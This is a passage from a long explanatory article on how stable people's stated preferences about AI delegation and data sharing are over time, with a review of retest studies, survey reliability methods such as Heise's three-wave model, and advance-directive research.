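# How stable are people's stated preferences about what AI may do for them?

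## What is a stated preference about AI, and how is its stability measured?

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, in a survey or in a settings menu. Preferences about AI mostly concern what work an AI system may do for someone and what it may know about them. Suppose Anna says in a January survey that an AI may answer her email and read her calendar. In June she takes the same survey and says yes to the calendar but no to the email. She may have changed her mind, had no firm view in January, pictured work email the first time and messages from her family the second, or ticked the wrong box. We can't tell from the two answers alone which of these happened, and whoever set up her assistant based on the January answer should respond differently to each.

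Anna's answer about email expresses a delegation preference, which concerns the tasks or decisions an AI may carry out and how much control a human keeps. (Letting an AI draft replies for her approval gives it less authority than letting it send them.) Her answer about the calendar expresses a data-sharing preference, which concerns the personal data an AI may see, keep or pass on. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices suggest they want. If Anna says no to the email feature but then leaves it switched on for a year, her conduct suggests that she wants it, though perhaps only weakly, since people leave many features on whether or not they want them. Economists have long worked with this contrast between stated and revealed preferences. They can infer preferences for ordinary goods from what people buy, but people don't buy shares of a national park, so economists have to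 ask what they would pay. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* (Jorgensen, 2023) reviews how far the answers can be trusted.

The answers matter because developers use them to shape how AI behaves. Preference learning means fitting a model to people's choices or ratings so that it predicts what they prefer. The model is often Bradley–Terry, which converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. An alignment target is whatever developers train or instruct an AI to satisfy, such as a person's stated, revealed or considered preferences. Usually the data come from one sitting. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants medical resources spread equally across hospitals one day and concentrated where they treat the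 most patients the next, though nothing relevant has happened in between. A survey on either day would record a clear preference and miss the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should follow a change that comes from reflection and disregard one that comes from tiredness, but that a record of choices alone doesn't show what caused the change.

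### Four things that go by the name of instability

In the simplest case of instability, a person later gives a different answer to the same question, even though the wording and circumstances have not changed. Researchers look for this with a retest, which means asking the same person the same question again after an interval. Ideally, they want to know the preference's temporal stability, which is how far the underlying view stays the same over time once answering error is removed.

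People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Anna might agree in the morning that "an assistant may handle routine messages" and refuse in the afternoon to let "a company's software read and answer private mail". She is unlikely to have changed her mind within a few hours. She may instead have a constructed preference, one she formed while answering, based on whatever the question brought to mind. Or she may have had no view beforehand, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

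Context dependence can look like instability. Suppose that from January to June, Anna is happy for an AI to reply to a delivery firm and unhappy for it to reply to her sister. If she is asked only "may an AI answer your email?", she has to supply the situation herself. If she thinks of the delivery firm in January and of her sister in June, her answer will change while both preferences stay the same.

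Finally, people's behaviour can differ from their stated preferences. Privacy researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the reported gap between people's concern about privacy and what they do with their data. This gap can be very stable. Someone who tells every interviewer that no AI may see her calendar, but clicks "allow" whenever an app requests access, would score as perfectly stable on a retest of her answers.

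All of this concerns individuals, and a population average can stay the same while individuals change their answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people would let an AI answer their email in January and 60 would in June, but 15 have switched from yes to no and 15 from no to yes. A newspaper would report that opinion hadn't changed, but an assistant still set to the January answers would have the wrong settings for 30 people.

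A group's average answer can also shift while its members keep roughly the same order relative to one another. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) gives an example from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Among 821 people who answered the question three times, the share with "hardly any" confidence in the people running banks and financial institutions rose from 15% in 2006 to 23% in 2008 and 42% in 2010. Yet the order of individuals, from most to least confident, mostly held. Its stability from one interview to the next averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean no reshuffling beyond answering error. The shift in the average is what matters for a single rule that covers everybody, while an assistant that serves one person depends on how stable that person's own preferences are.

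### Counting changed answers

The simplest measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of answers that change when people are asked the same question twice. If 22 of 100 people change their answer, the flip rate is 22%.

When researchers ask a person the same question many times, they can instead use the minority share, which is the share of answers that differ from the person's most frequent one. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants descriptions of two patients and asked which should get the one available kidney, repeating the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. For each pair, they measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their most frequent one. On one hard case, stability averaged 85.8%, so the minority share averaged about 14%.

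If a person's minority share is 14% over a long run of askings, two of their answers picked at random will differ about 24% of the time, so the flip rate is higher than the minority share. The answers differ if the first is the usual one and the second is not (0.86 × 0.14), or the other way round (0.14 × 0.86), which adds up to 2 × 0.14 × 0.86. The two measures are equal only at zero, for someone who always gives the same answer, and at 50%, for someone who gives each answer half the time.

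Group averages need a further correction because people differ in how consistent they are. In the kidney study, some participants never departed from their usual choice on the hard cases, while others split their answers evenly. The standard deviation was about 14 percentage points, which brings the flip rate for the whole group nearer to 20% than 24%. Keswani and colleagues report that people changed their response 6 to 20% of the time, but they count departures from each person's usual answer. A person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time has a flip rate of 32%.

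Neither number allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa does:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 18% of people flip, so 82% give the same answer both times. If half the people say yes on each occasion, unrelated answers would match half the time, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. If 90% say yes on each occasion, unrelated answers would match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so kappa is zero even though the flip rate is the same. This matters for lopsided questions, such as whether an AI may pass on someone's medical records. Nearly everyone may say no both times, but the few who say yes in June may be no more likely than anyone else to have said yes in January.

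Keswani and colleagues applied a measure related to kappa to models of people's choices instead of to the answers themselves. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random choices, and corrected the overlap for chance. This measure picks up changes across the whole pattern of someone's choices, not just on the repeated questions. But even a perfectly consistent person may not get a perfect score, because a model fitted to 60 choices only approximates their preferences. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this error by simulating a decision-maker who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the simulated choices agreed on only about 88% of cases. For real participants the figure was about 80%, so more than half of the apparent disagreement would have appeared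 even if everyone had been perfectly consistent.

The usual measure of stability for graded answers, such as a 0-to-10 rating of comfort with an AI reading one's calendar, is the retest correlation. Jorgensen stresses that this kind of consistency requires people to keep the same rank order, not to repeat their answers. If a data leak makes everyone answer two points lower in June, the correlation is still 1, although the flip rate is 100%. Real data can combine a shift in the average with separate changes by individuals. *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006) reports on a random sample of people who said three times in five weeks how much they would pay for a hypothetical health intervention. The average shifted between the first and second interviews, and some individuals also seem to have changed their answers beyond that shift.

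The retest correlation is used to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than error. In the sound retests of willingness to pay that Jorgensen reviews, most correlations lie between 0.50 and 0.70. Such a figure can be read as the question's reliability only if no one's real view changed between the two askings.

### Slips and changes of mind

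A person whose preference never changes can still give different answers when asked the same question twice. If she slips one time in ten, because she misreads the question, loses focus or hits the wrong button, her answers will differ whenever she slips on exactly one of the two occasions. That happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, estimate how often people slip by asking the same question twice in one sitting, with many others in between, and assuming that nobody changes their real view within the hour. With a slip rate of e, the flip rate of a fixed preference is 2e(1 − e), so if 32% of answers reverse within the sitting, e must be 0.2. Any extra reversals between sittings then measure change. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, split the variation in answers into differences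 between people, true changes of mind and random error. They also note that people agree with themselves more when the two askings are close together than when more time has passed, which random error alone can't explain.

Suppose Anna and 99 others are asked whether they want an AI to answer their email. Half do and half don't, but each person mistakenly gives the opposite answer one time in ten. If they are asked twice in one sitting, about 18 of the 100 will contradict themselves. Now suppose they are asked once in January and again in June, and 22 give different answers. Someone whose view hasn't changed will give different answers 18% of the time. Someone whose view has changed will do so 82% of the time, because a mistake hides the change in the other 18% of cases. If c is the share of people whose view changed, then 0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c = 0.22. This gives c = 0.0625, so only about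 six of the 100 people changed their minds, even though 22 gave different answers.

The same reasoning can distinguish two people whose raw records look alike. Birnbaum and Bahra invent Jane and Joe, who each face two versions of a choice between a better and a plainly worse gamble in each of 20 rounds. Jane picks the worse gamble in 33% of her choices and Joe in 30%. Jane gets exactly one version wrong in nine rounds and both wrong in two, which is about what a slip rate of 0.34 would produce by itself. Joe gets exactly one wrong in four rounds and both wrong in another four. His slip rate is about 0.11, which by itself should produce less than one double error in 20 rounds. The best explanation is that Joe really preferred the worse gamble in about a quarter of the rounds, and perhaps learned to prefer the better one as he went along.

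"Slip" and "error" are slightly unfair words here, since they suggest carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues timed their participants and found that, on the hard cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. People seem to have been hesitating over a close call, since each participant's answers were also less stable the more similarly that participant appeared to score the two patients. The calculation counts both hesitations and wrong clicks as variation that doesn't carry over to the next time the question is asked.

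### Three waves instead of two

Most surveys don't ask the same thing twice in one sitting. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a method that estimates stability without this repetition, provided that the same people answer on three occasions, or waves. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* derives the method step by step.

If each answer is a true view plus random error, the correlation between an answer and the true view behind it is √R, where R is the question's reliability. Anna's January answer is linked to her June answer through her true views in those two months. The correlation between the January and June views is their stability, s₁₂. Multiplying the correlations along this path gives the correlation between the answers, √R × s₁₂ × √R = R × s₁₂.

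With two waves that is a dead end. A correlation of 0.56 could come from a poor question and completely fixed views (0.56 × 1), from a flawless question and a great deal of real change (1 × 0.56), or from anything in between. There is one equation and it has two unknowns. A third wave in December adds two more equations and only one more unknown, s₂₃, the stability from June to December:

r₁₂ = R × s₁₂
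r₂₃ = R × s₂₃
r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiply the first two, divide by the last, and the stabilities cancel:

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose the correlations are 0.56 from January to June, 0.56 from June to December and 0.49 from January to December. The reliability, R, is then 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.49 = 0.64. The stability of the underlying view is 0.56 / 0.64 = 0.875 from January to June, the same from June to December, and 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77, from January to December.

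The method works because error weakens the correlation between any two answers equally, however far apart they are, while the effect of real change grows over time. Error alone would leave the correlation between January and December at 0.56, the same as between January and June, whereas change alone would lower it to 0.56 × 0.56, or 0.31. The observed 0.49 lies between the two, much closer to the figure for error alone. The hundred people above would produce these correlations, because for a yes-or-no question with an even split, a slip rate of one in ten gives a reliability of 0.64, and six changed minds in a hundred give a stability of 0.875.

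A reliability of 0.64 is typical for attitude questions. Hout and Hastings applied the method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey and found an average of 0.88 for facts and 0.66 for attitudes. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites similar figures from earlier work by Duane Alwin, 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for other questions.

The three-wave method can also show that a question is reliable when a simple retest suggests it isn't. Valera tested the knowledge of 74 adults before a three-day course on family planning, straight after it and six months later. The first two scores correlated at 0.59, which would suggest mediocre reliability, but the three-wave estimate of reliability was 0.98. The correlation was low because the course had changed how much people knew relative to one another, and stability from the first test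 to the last was only about 0.3.

### When the assumptions fail

Heise's method assumes that errors on different occasions are unrelated to one another and to the true view. It also assumes that the question is equally reliable in every wave. A variant by Wiley and Wiley instead assumes the same amount of error in every wave, which is safer if people's views are spreading apart. Finally, Heise's method assumes that the January view influences the December view only through the June view, so a person whose view has changed has no special tendency to change back.

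Real events easily violate that last condition. The General Social Survey asked about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush as president between the second and third waves, and the 2010 answers had almost no correlation with those from 2006. Hout and Hastings divided by that near-zero correlation and got a reliability of 10.0, when the maximum is 1. They suspect a milder form of the same problem in the employment questions, because people who had work in 2006 and lost it in the recession were probably more likely to be working again by 2010 than people who had no work in 2006.

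A reliability of 10 is obviously impossible, but a wrong estimate can also look plausible. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years, then fitted a four-wave version of the model. The model fitted the data very well, and it put the reliability of the counts at about 0.64 and the year-to-year stability of output at about 0.95. That reliability would mean that clerical mistakes made up more than a third of the variation in a simple count of articles. So they counted one year again from a different index. The two counts agreed closely, and the reliability came out at about 0.94.

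Their explanation is that each chemist had a steady propensity to publish, with good and bad years around it. A good year was perfectly real, since the articles existed, but it didn't carry over into the next year, and the model had booked it as error. (A rival model, in which the two indexes made the same mistakes, fitted exactly as well. Hargens and his co-authors rejected it because they couldn't imagine how that would come about.)

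Preferences about AI can also change temporarily. Suppose news of a data leak makes Anna unwilling to share her calendar in June, but she returns to her usual view by December. The three-wave method will count her June answer as noise, although she meant it, and an assistant that kept reading her calendar that month would have acted against her wishes. The "error" in a three-wave estimate is better understood as everything that does not last until the next wave.

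*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) shows that these estimates can also vary a lot from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and that minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly. In the example above, a January-to-December correlation of 0.45 instead of 0.49 would raise the estimated reliability from 0.64 to 0.70, and a correlation of 0.53 would lower it to 0.59. Sampling error alone can cause differences this large in a survey of a few hundred people.

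### Memory and dropout

Some people repeat an earlier survey answer because they remember it. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) repeated a question about 20 minutes and 127 other questions after its first appearance. They found that 60% of people could reproduce their earlier answer, and estimated that 17% did so from memory. The others who reproduced it had formed the same opinion again or guessed well. To estimate the effect of memory, researchers compare people who claim to remember their answer with people who say they don't, and attribute the first group's extra accuracy to memory.

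The effect of remembering earlier answers fades with time. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite an older Dutch study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated their answer after nine minutes and about 40% did after two weeks. In their own German panel, some people still remembered their answers after four months, but so few that they judge the risk of memory effects low after that long. Memory is therefore probably not a problem for a January-to-June retest.

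The slip-rate method needs questions repeated within one sitting, when people may remember their earlier answers. If half-remembered answers cut the reversals within the sitting from 18% to 10%, the same 22% reversal rate between January and June will seem to show that 15 people in a hundred changed their minds instead of six. Experimenters try to prevent this by making the repeats hard to recognize. Birnbaum and Bahra, in their second study, put at least 107 other choices between two showings of the same one, and both kidney studies shuffled the order of the features and the side of the screen on which each patient appeared. Waiting longer between repeats is an alternative, but it gives people time to really change their minds, and a simple retest counts those changes as unreliability.

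Asking people a question can also change how they answer it later. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) presents convincing evidence of this for at least some of that survey's questions. A question about calendar access could easily have this effect if it prompts people to check their settings for the first time.

The hardest bias to remove comes from who agrees to be surveyed again. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016) reports on a survey in which people chose between foods, some made with a new stem-cell technology, and could retake the survey six months later. Preferences looked very stable, but the people who opted for the retest had already been more consistent in the first round, so their results overstate the consistency of everyone else.

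Few retests correct for this, and the losses can be large. Keswani and colleagues analysed data from 404 of their 1,410 participants, those who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their larger study and analysed data from 52. If the people who left were like those who skipped the food retest, the published figures understate how often the public changes its answers.

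## How often do people repeat their choices when asked again?

Economists usually treat a person's willingness to take risks and to wait for rewards as fixed. If someone borrows more this year than last, economists look for the cause in prices or income rather than in a change in the person's preferences. Much of the evidence on whether people repeat their choices when asked again comes from researchers testing that assumption.

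In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests, and 109 of them repeated the tests six months later. Participants described themselves ("Are you generally a risk-taking person?"), reported how much they smoked, drank or gambled, and did tasks, mostly for real money, such as choosing between lotteries. The retest correlation averaged 0.68 for the self-descriptions, 0.65 for the reported habits and 0.46 for the tasks. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* treats a retest correlation of 0.8, usually after a week or two, as evidence of a reliable measure.

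The gap is wider in a much larger body of data. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from surveys with 579,114 respondents. It estimated reliability separately from lasting change, and found 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for tasks. This means that about three quarters of the differences between people on a typical task on a given day are random error. Reliability varied widely among reported activities, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

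*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviews published studies that gave people the same kinds of experimental choices more than once. In studies with at least 100 people, the correlations between tests range from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. Surprisingly, the correlations were not lower when the tests were further apart. Chuang and Schechter suspect that published studies overstate stability, because researchers who find no correlation may never write it up.

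Researchers visited villagers in Paraguay four times between 2002 and 2010. The villagers' survey answers about social preferences (how people weigh their own interests against other people's) were very stable. Their choices in risk experiments on different visits had a correlation of about zero. But the experiments often changed between visits, which made this a harder test of stability than repeating the same ones.

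### Why questionnaires repeat better than tasks

Frey and colleagues found that self-descriptions differed between people about as much as task results did, so similar answers across people don't explain why questionnaires look more stable than tasks. The number of questions doesn't explain the gap either. Longer measures are generally more reliable, but in the data Bagaïni and colleagues pooled, the self-descriptions were mostly single questions and the tasks mostly had many rounds. Real money also doesn't seem to be the problem, since Chuang and Schechter found no systematic difference between paid and hypothetical choices.

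The difficulty of the tasks may better explain why people repeated their choices less consistently than their questionnaire answers. Half of the Paraguayan villagers had five years of schooling or less, and Chuang and Schechter cite Canadian evidence that simple risk tasks work better than complex ones for people who are weak with numbers. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the young adults in Basel and Berlin showed it too.

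The lottery tasks seem to measure something different from the questionnaires, or several different things, rather than just the same trait with noise. Combining several noisy measurements of one trait should cancel much of the noise, but when Frey and colleagues combined the tasks into one score, it was not much more stable than the separate tasks. They also corrected the correlations between tasks and questionnaires for unreliability, and a clear gap remained.

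The explanation that fits best is that people answer some questions from memory and construct their answers to others on the spot. Someone who is asked whether she takes risks can think back over years of her own behaviour, and she will probably remember much the same episodes if asked again in six months. She has no such history with a lottery on a screen, so she has to construct a preference from the numbers, the layout and her mood, which differ from task to task. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

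Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity measures which suggests that self-descriptions are more than flattering stories people repeat about themselves. Descriptions by people who knew the person correlated at about 0.5 with self-descriptions, but at only about 0.1 with tasks. But a stable self-description may be a poor guide to a particular choice. In the Basel and Berlin data, the average correlation between a self-description and a task was 0.06. By analogy, Anna could say every year that she is "comfortable with AI", and we might be unable to predict from this whether she would let it email her sister.

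On some tasks, people's answers are much more stable than average. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (Wölbert and Riedl, 2013) reports high reliability for two choice tasks and calls people's characteristics "remarkably stable". In Chuang and Schechter's tables, the correlations for that study's 53 Dutch students after five to ten weeks are 0.61 to 0.68 for patience and 0.36 to 0.68 for risk.

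### Patience over a year and over twelve weeks

For *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) ran an experiment at a centre in Boston that helps people on low incomes with their tax returns. Visitors made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten was paid for one of their choices. About 55% preferred $35 at once to $50 in a month in both 2007 and 2008, but these totals don't show whether individuals repeated their choices.

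The 203 people who took part in both years, and whose answers were orderly enough to analyse, repeated 73% of their choices. About half would have matched by chance. The correlation between the two years was 0.46. Each list of choices has a switch point, the sum at which a person stops taking the early money and starts waiting for the $50. In a given list, 43% of people had the same switch point in both years, and 29% did in all three lists. Among the rest, some switch points rose and others fell, so the average stayed about the same.

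Meier and Sprenger checked participants' tax records, with their permission, and found that changes in income, unemployment and family size did not predict whose choices would change. Chuang and Schechter likewise found almost no effect of lost income, theft or illness in Paraguay. Other studies in their review do report effects of droughts, floods and financial crises, so big shocks may matter. But a system that waited for a visible life event before asking people again would have missed most of the changes in Boston.

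When people are asked only twice, it is hard to tell drift in their preferences from noise. Wiegand, Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway surveyed 153 Oregon students up to seven times in twelve weeks (Wiegand 2026, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*). The students chose between tickets for an early $300 prize draw and 242 tickets for a later one. The researchers varied the number of early tickets from 202 to 244 in steps of two, so they could detect very small changes in preference.

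People changed their answer to the same question in about 60% of the comparisons between one survey and the next. The figure falls to 31% if a shift of up to six tickets counts as no change. How often answers change therefore depends heavily on how fine the scale is, and a 0-to-10 rating will look less stable than a yes or no from the same person.

Among the 79 students who completed every survey, patience fell on average. At the start, the typical student would have accepted about 234 tickets immediately instead of 242 in two weeks. By the end, they would have accepted about 228. Forty-seven students became less patient and 25 became more patient, so an assistant that adjusted everyone's settings to follow the average would have moved about a third of them in the wrong direction. The other seven didn't change, but they also gave the same answer however long the delay was, so their stability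 may be poor evidence of how they value time.

Wiegand doubts that patience would keep falling over longer periods, and suggests that the decline was a short-term drift or a side effect of asking so often. If it was a side effect, the repeated questions caused part of the instability they were meant to measure.

### Choosing between described options

A choice experiment comes closer to a question about AI permissions, because people pick between options that differ in several features at once. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2017), in *Choice consistency and preference stability in test-retests of discrete choice experiment*, asked 1,000 people in Switzerland about removing traces of medicines and other chemicals from water. In each of six questions, respondents chose between two clean-up policies that would raise their water bill and no change. Of the 1,000, 304 answered again after six months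 and 245 after two years.

Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, had 25 people in Copenhagen make twelve choices between bags of apples in each of two sessions, two weeks apart. After each session, participants took home the apples they had picked in one randomly drawn choice and paid for them from a voucher. Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*, repeated their survey after a year. A German survey about wind turbines in the landscape gave people five choices with three options each, then gave them the same choices again eleven months later.

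| Subject | Source | Time between askings | Same option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pollution | Brouwer and colleagues | Minutes | 80% |
| Apples, with real payment | Mørkbak and Olsen | Two weeks | 79% |
| Water pollution | Brouwer and colleagues | Six months | 63% |
| Wind turbines | German survey | Eleven months | 59% |
| Natural areas | Schaafsma and colleagues | One year | 57% |
| Water pollution | Brouwer and colleagues | Two years | 59% |

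The figures for six months and longer are lower than the 73% from Boston, but people in Boston had only two options. If three options are equally popular, unrelated answers match a third of the time, and 59% agreement gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.39. Kappa for the Boston choices is about 0.46, which is only modestly higher. Kappa was 0.62 for the apples, where chance alone would have produced 45% agreement. Mørkbak and Olsen cite two earlier retests about health care, both within a couple of months, with similar kappas of 0.65 and 0.64.

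The Swiss survey shows how early the switching happens. A fifth of people contradicted themselves within minutes, when the first question came up again later in the same survey. After six months 37% of choices had changed, and after two years 41%. If views had been drifting steadily, the extra eighteen months should have done far more damage. More probably, a large part of the switching is variation that is there from the start, plus some real change in the first months. (The comparison is rough, since the people who answered the repeated question were not the same group as those who came back.)

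People were also poor judges of their own consistency. When Mørkbak and Olsen asked participants whether they had changed any answers, 68% didn't know. Those who said they hadn't changed any answers repeated 90% of their choices, compared with 83% for those who said they had. A developer may therefore learn less from asking "is this still what you want?" than from asking the original question again.

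### When the average and the individuals disagree

In the Swiss survey, the share of people picking each option hardly changed between rounds. Between the first and last rounds, 41% of individual choices changed, but switches in one direction largely cancelled out switches in the other. The weights that a statistical model gave to each feature didn't differ significantly between those two rounds.

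Yet among people who answered all three surveys, the amount they would apparently pay for cleaner water fell by 25% in six months and was still 15% down after two years. This can happen because willingness to pay is the weight on a feature divided by the weight on its price. If the weight on clean water falls by 10% and the weight on price rises by 10%, willingness to pay falls by 18% (0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82), even though either shift may be too small to detect by itself. Similarly, Schaafsma and colleagues found that the values of single features differed only weakly between the two years, but that those differences could produce clearly different values for a whole policy.

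A finding of "no significant change" also deserves some suspicion. Brouwer and colleagues asked people directly for the most they would pay, and also inferred it from their choices. The direct answers fell by 18% over two years, but Brouwer and colleagues call them stable because the drop wasn't statistically significant. The choice-based figure counts as unstable even though it fell by less. In the apple study, the extra price people would pay for red apples rose from 41 to 74 kroner, which also counted as no significant change because an estimate from 25 people is so imprecise.

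Question order mattered more than the passage of two years. In the last Swiss survey, people who named their maximum before making the choices offered an average of 157 francs a year, compared with 95 francs for people who named it afterwards.

### Close calls and deliberate mixing

People switch most when the options are nearly equal in value to them. The Bradley–Terry model shows why. If option A scores higher than option B by a difference d, the probability of choosing A is

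P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the flip rate is 2 × P(A) × (1 − P(A)). With no difference in score, that is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 39%, a difference of 2 gives 21% and a difference of 3 gives 9%. The person's preferences stay exactly the same in all four cases.

The retests fit this pattern. In Mørkbak and Olsen's study, people were much more likely to choose the same bag of apples again when its estimated advantage for them over the next-best bag was larger. People who took longer over the retest repeated fewer choices. In Switzerland, people more often repeated choices they had felt certain about and choices between very different policies, though the second effect had faded after two years. Brouwer and colleagues attributed the fading to learning.

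People are also less consistent when a choice is complex. Someone who has to weigh risk, region, years of research and price may focus mainly on price one day and on risk another. Understanding the choice helps, as the Swiss respondents who found it clear what they were paying for were more consistent. Answers should likewise be less consistent when a permission screen bundles the calendar, contacts and email into one request.

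*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, 2017) showed that some people change their answers on purpose. Participants faced the same choice between lotteries several times in a row and were told beforehand that it would repeat. The repeats were seconds apart, too soon for anyone to forget their previous answer or change their mind about money. A large majority still varied their answers, almost always on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Some paid a small fee to let a coin toss decide.

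Choosing sometimes one option and sometimes the other makes no sense for someone who only wants the higher expected value. If A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 9, choosing each half the time is worth 9.5 on average, which is less than always choosing A. Mixing becomes attractive if she can't tell which is better and would rather not rely entirely on one, much as an investor splits her savings among several investments.

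Deliberate mixing and error can produce identical records, but they call for different responses. Someone who clicked the wrong button will correct the answer if shown it, while someone who was mixing will stand by both answers and keep varying them even if the question is made clearer. The slip-rate method counts this mixing as error. People have less obvious reason to mix when giving a single standing instruction, since there is no series of answers to spread the risk over.

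### Instructions for medical treatment

People have long given standing instructions about their medical care. In an advance directive, a person sets out which treatments doctors should give or withhold if she can no longer decide for herself. Doctors may act on it years later, when they can't ask her whether she has changed her mind.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, reviewed 59 longitudinal studies. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate stability, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The review didn't combine the results into one estimate because the studies differed so much in their questions, intervals and definitions of stability.

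Seventy per cent agreement is weaker evidence of stable preferences if most people give the same answer. If 80% refuse a treatment the first time they are asked and 80% refuse it the second time, 68% would give the same answer both times by chance alone.

The review also found that people generally stuck to refusals more than to requests for treatment. Random slips can produce this pattern wherever most people want to refuse, even if refusals are no firmer than acceptances. Suppose 80 of 100 people truly want to refuse, 20 want the treatment, nobody changes their mind, and everyone gives the wrong answer one time in ten. About 88% of those who refuse at first will refuse again, but only 65% of those who accept at first will accept again, because about 8 of the 26 people who accept at first actually want to refuse. A study would have to correct for this effect to show that refusals are firmer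 and that an agent can rely on them for longer.

Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable preferences than older people without a serious illness. The question is probably less hypothetical for the patients. Nine studies looked at whether people changed their minds when their health changed, and they found no consistent link. A change in health was therefore a poor signal that it was time to ask again, as the obvious event was for the Boston taxpayers.

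Preferences were also more stable among people with more education and among those who had already done advance care planning, which usually means discussing the options with family or a doctor. Those conversations may help people form a lasting view, or people with settled views may be more likely to start them.

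## Do people have a view before they are asked?

People who have discussed life support with a doctor probably have a view on it before a researcher asks. But if a survey is the first place someone reads a question about whether an AI may negotiate with her insurer, she may not have a view yet. She will probably answer anyway, and in the data her answer will look the same as one from someone who already had a view.

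Political scientists have argued about such answers since the 1960s. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, give two typical examples from an American survey in which the same people answered the same questions in January and June 1980. One question was about how hard the country should try to get along with Russia, and the other about cutting government services. Only about half the people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

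### Coin tosses or vague questions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people who answer policy questions have no opinion on them. His data came from three rounds of interviews with the same Americans, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third better.

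Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and nearly everyone else answered more or less at random. This explanation fit the answers almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. He thought fewer than one person in five had a real view on it. The explanation fit somewhat less well for other questions, and he supposed that a few people really had changed their minds on those.

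Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data and attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions. Someone with a steady view can answer a vague question differently each time if she interprets it differently. When Achen estimated this error and allowed for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which fits poorly with a theory that divides the public into people with opinions and people without. He noted that Converse had revised the questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simplistic wording made them so hard to answer.

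Some arithmetic shows why this was so hard to settle. Suppose opinion is evenly split, 30% of people have a fixed view and 70% toss a coin. The first group always repeats its answer and the second does so half the time, which gives 65% agreement, or 13 in 20. Now suppose that everybody has a fixed view but gives the wrong answer 23% of the time. That also gives 65%. A third interview doesn't help, because the share of people who give the same answer every time is still identical:

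| Times asked | Same answer every time, if 30% have fixed views and 70% toss coins | Same answer every time, if all have fixed views and slip 23% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 10 | 30% | 8% |

The idea that people's opinions are partly random and Achen's explanation predict different results only once people have been asked the same question at least four times, and even then the difference grows slowly. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney) cites analyses of four-wave surveys whose results fit real randomness better.

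Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder agreed with Achen in 2008. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject and found that the combined scores were much more stable than single answers. Freeder and colleagues found the same with four economic questions that Americans answered in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years averaged 0.43 for a single question and was 0.61 for all four combined.

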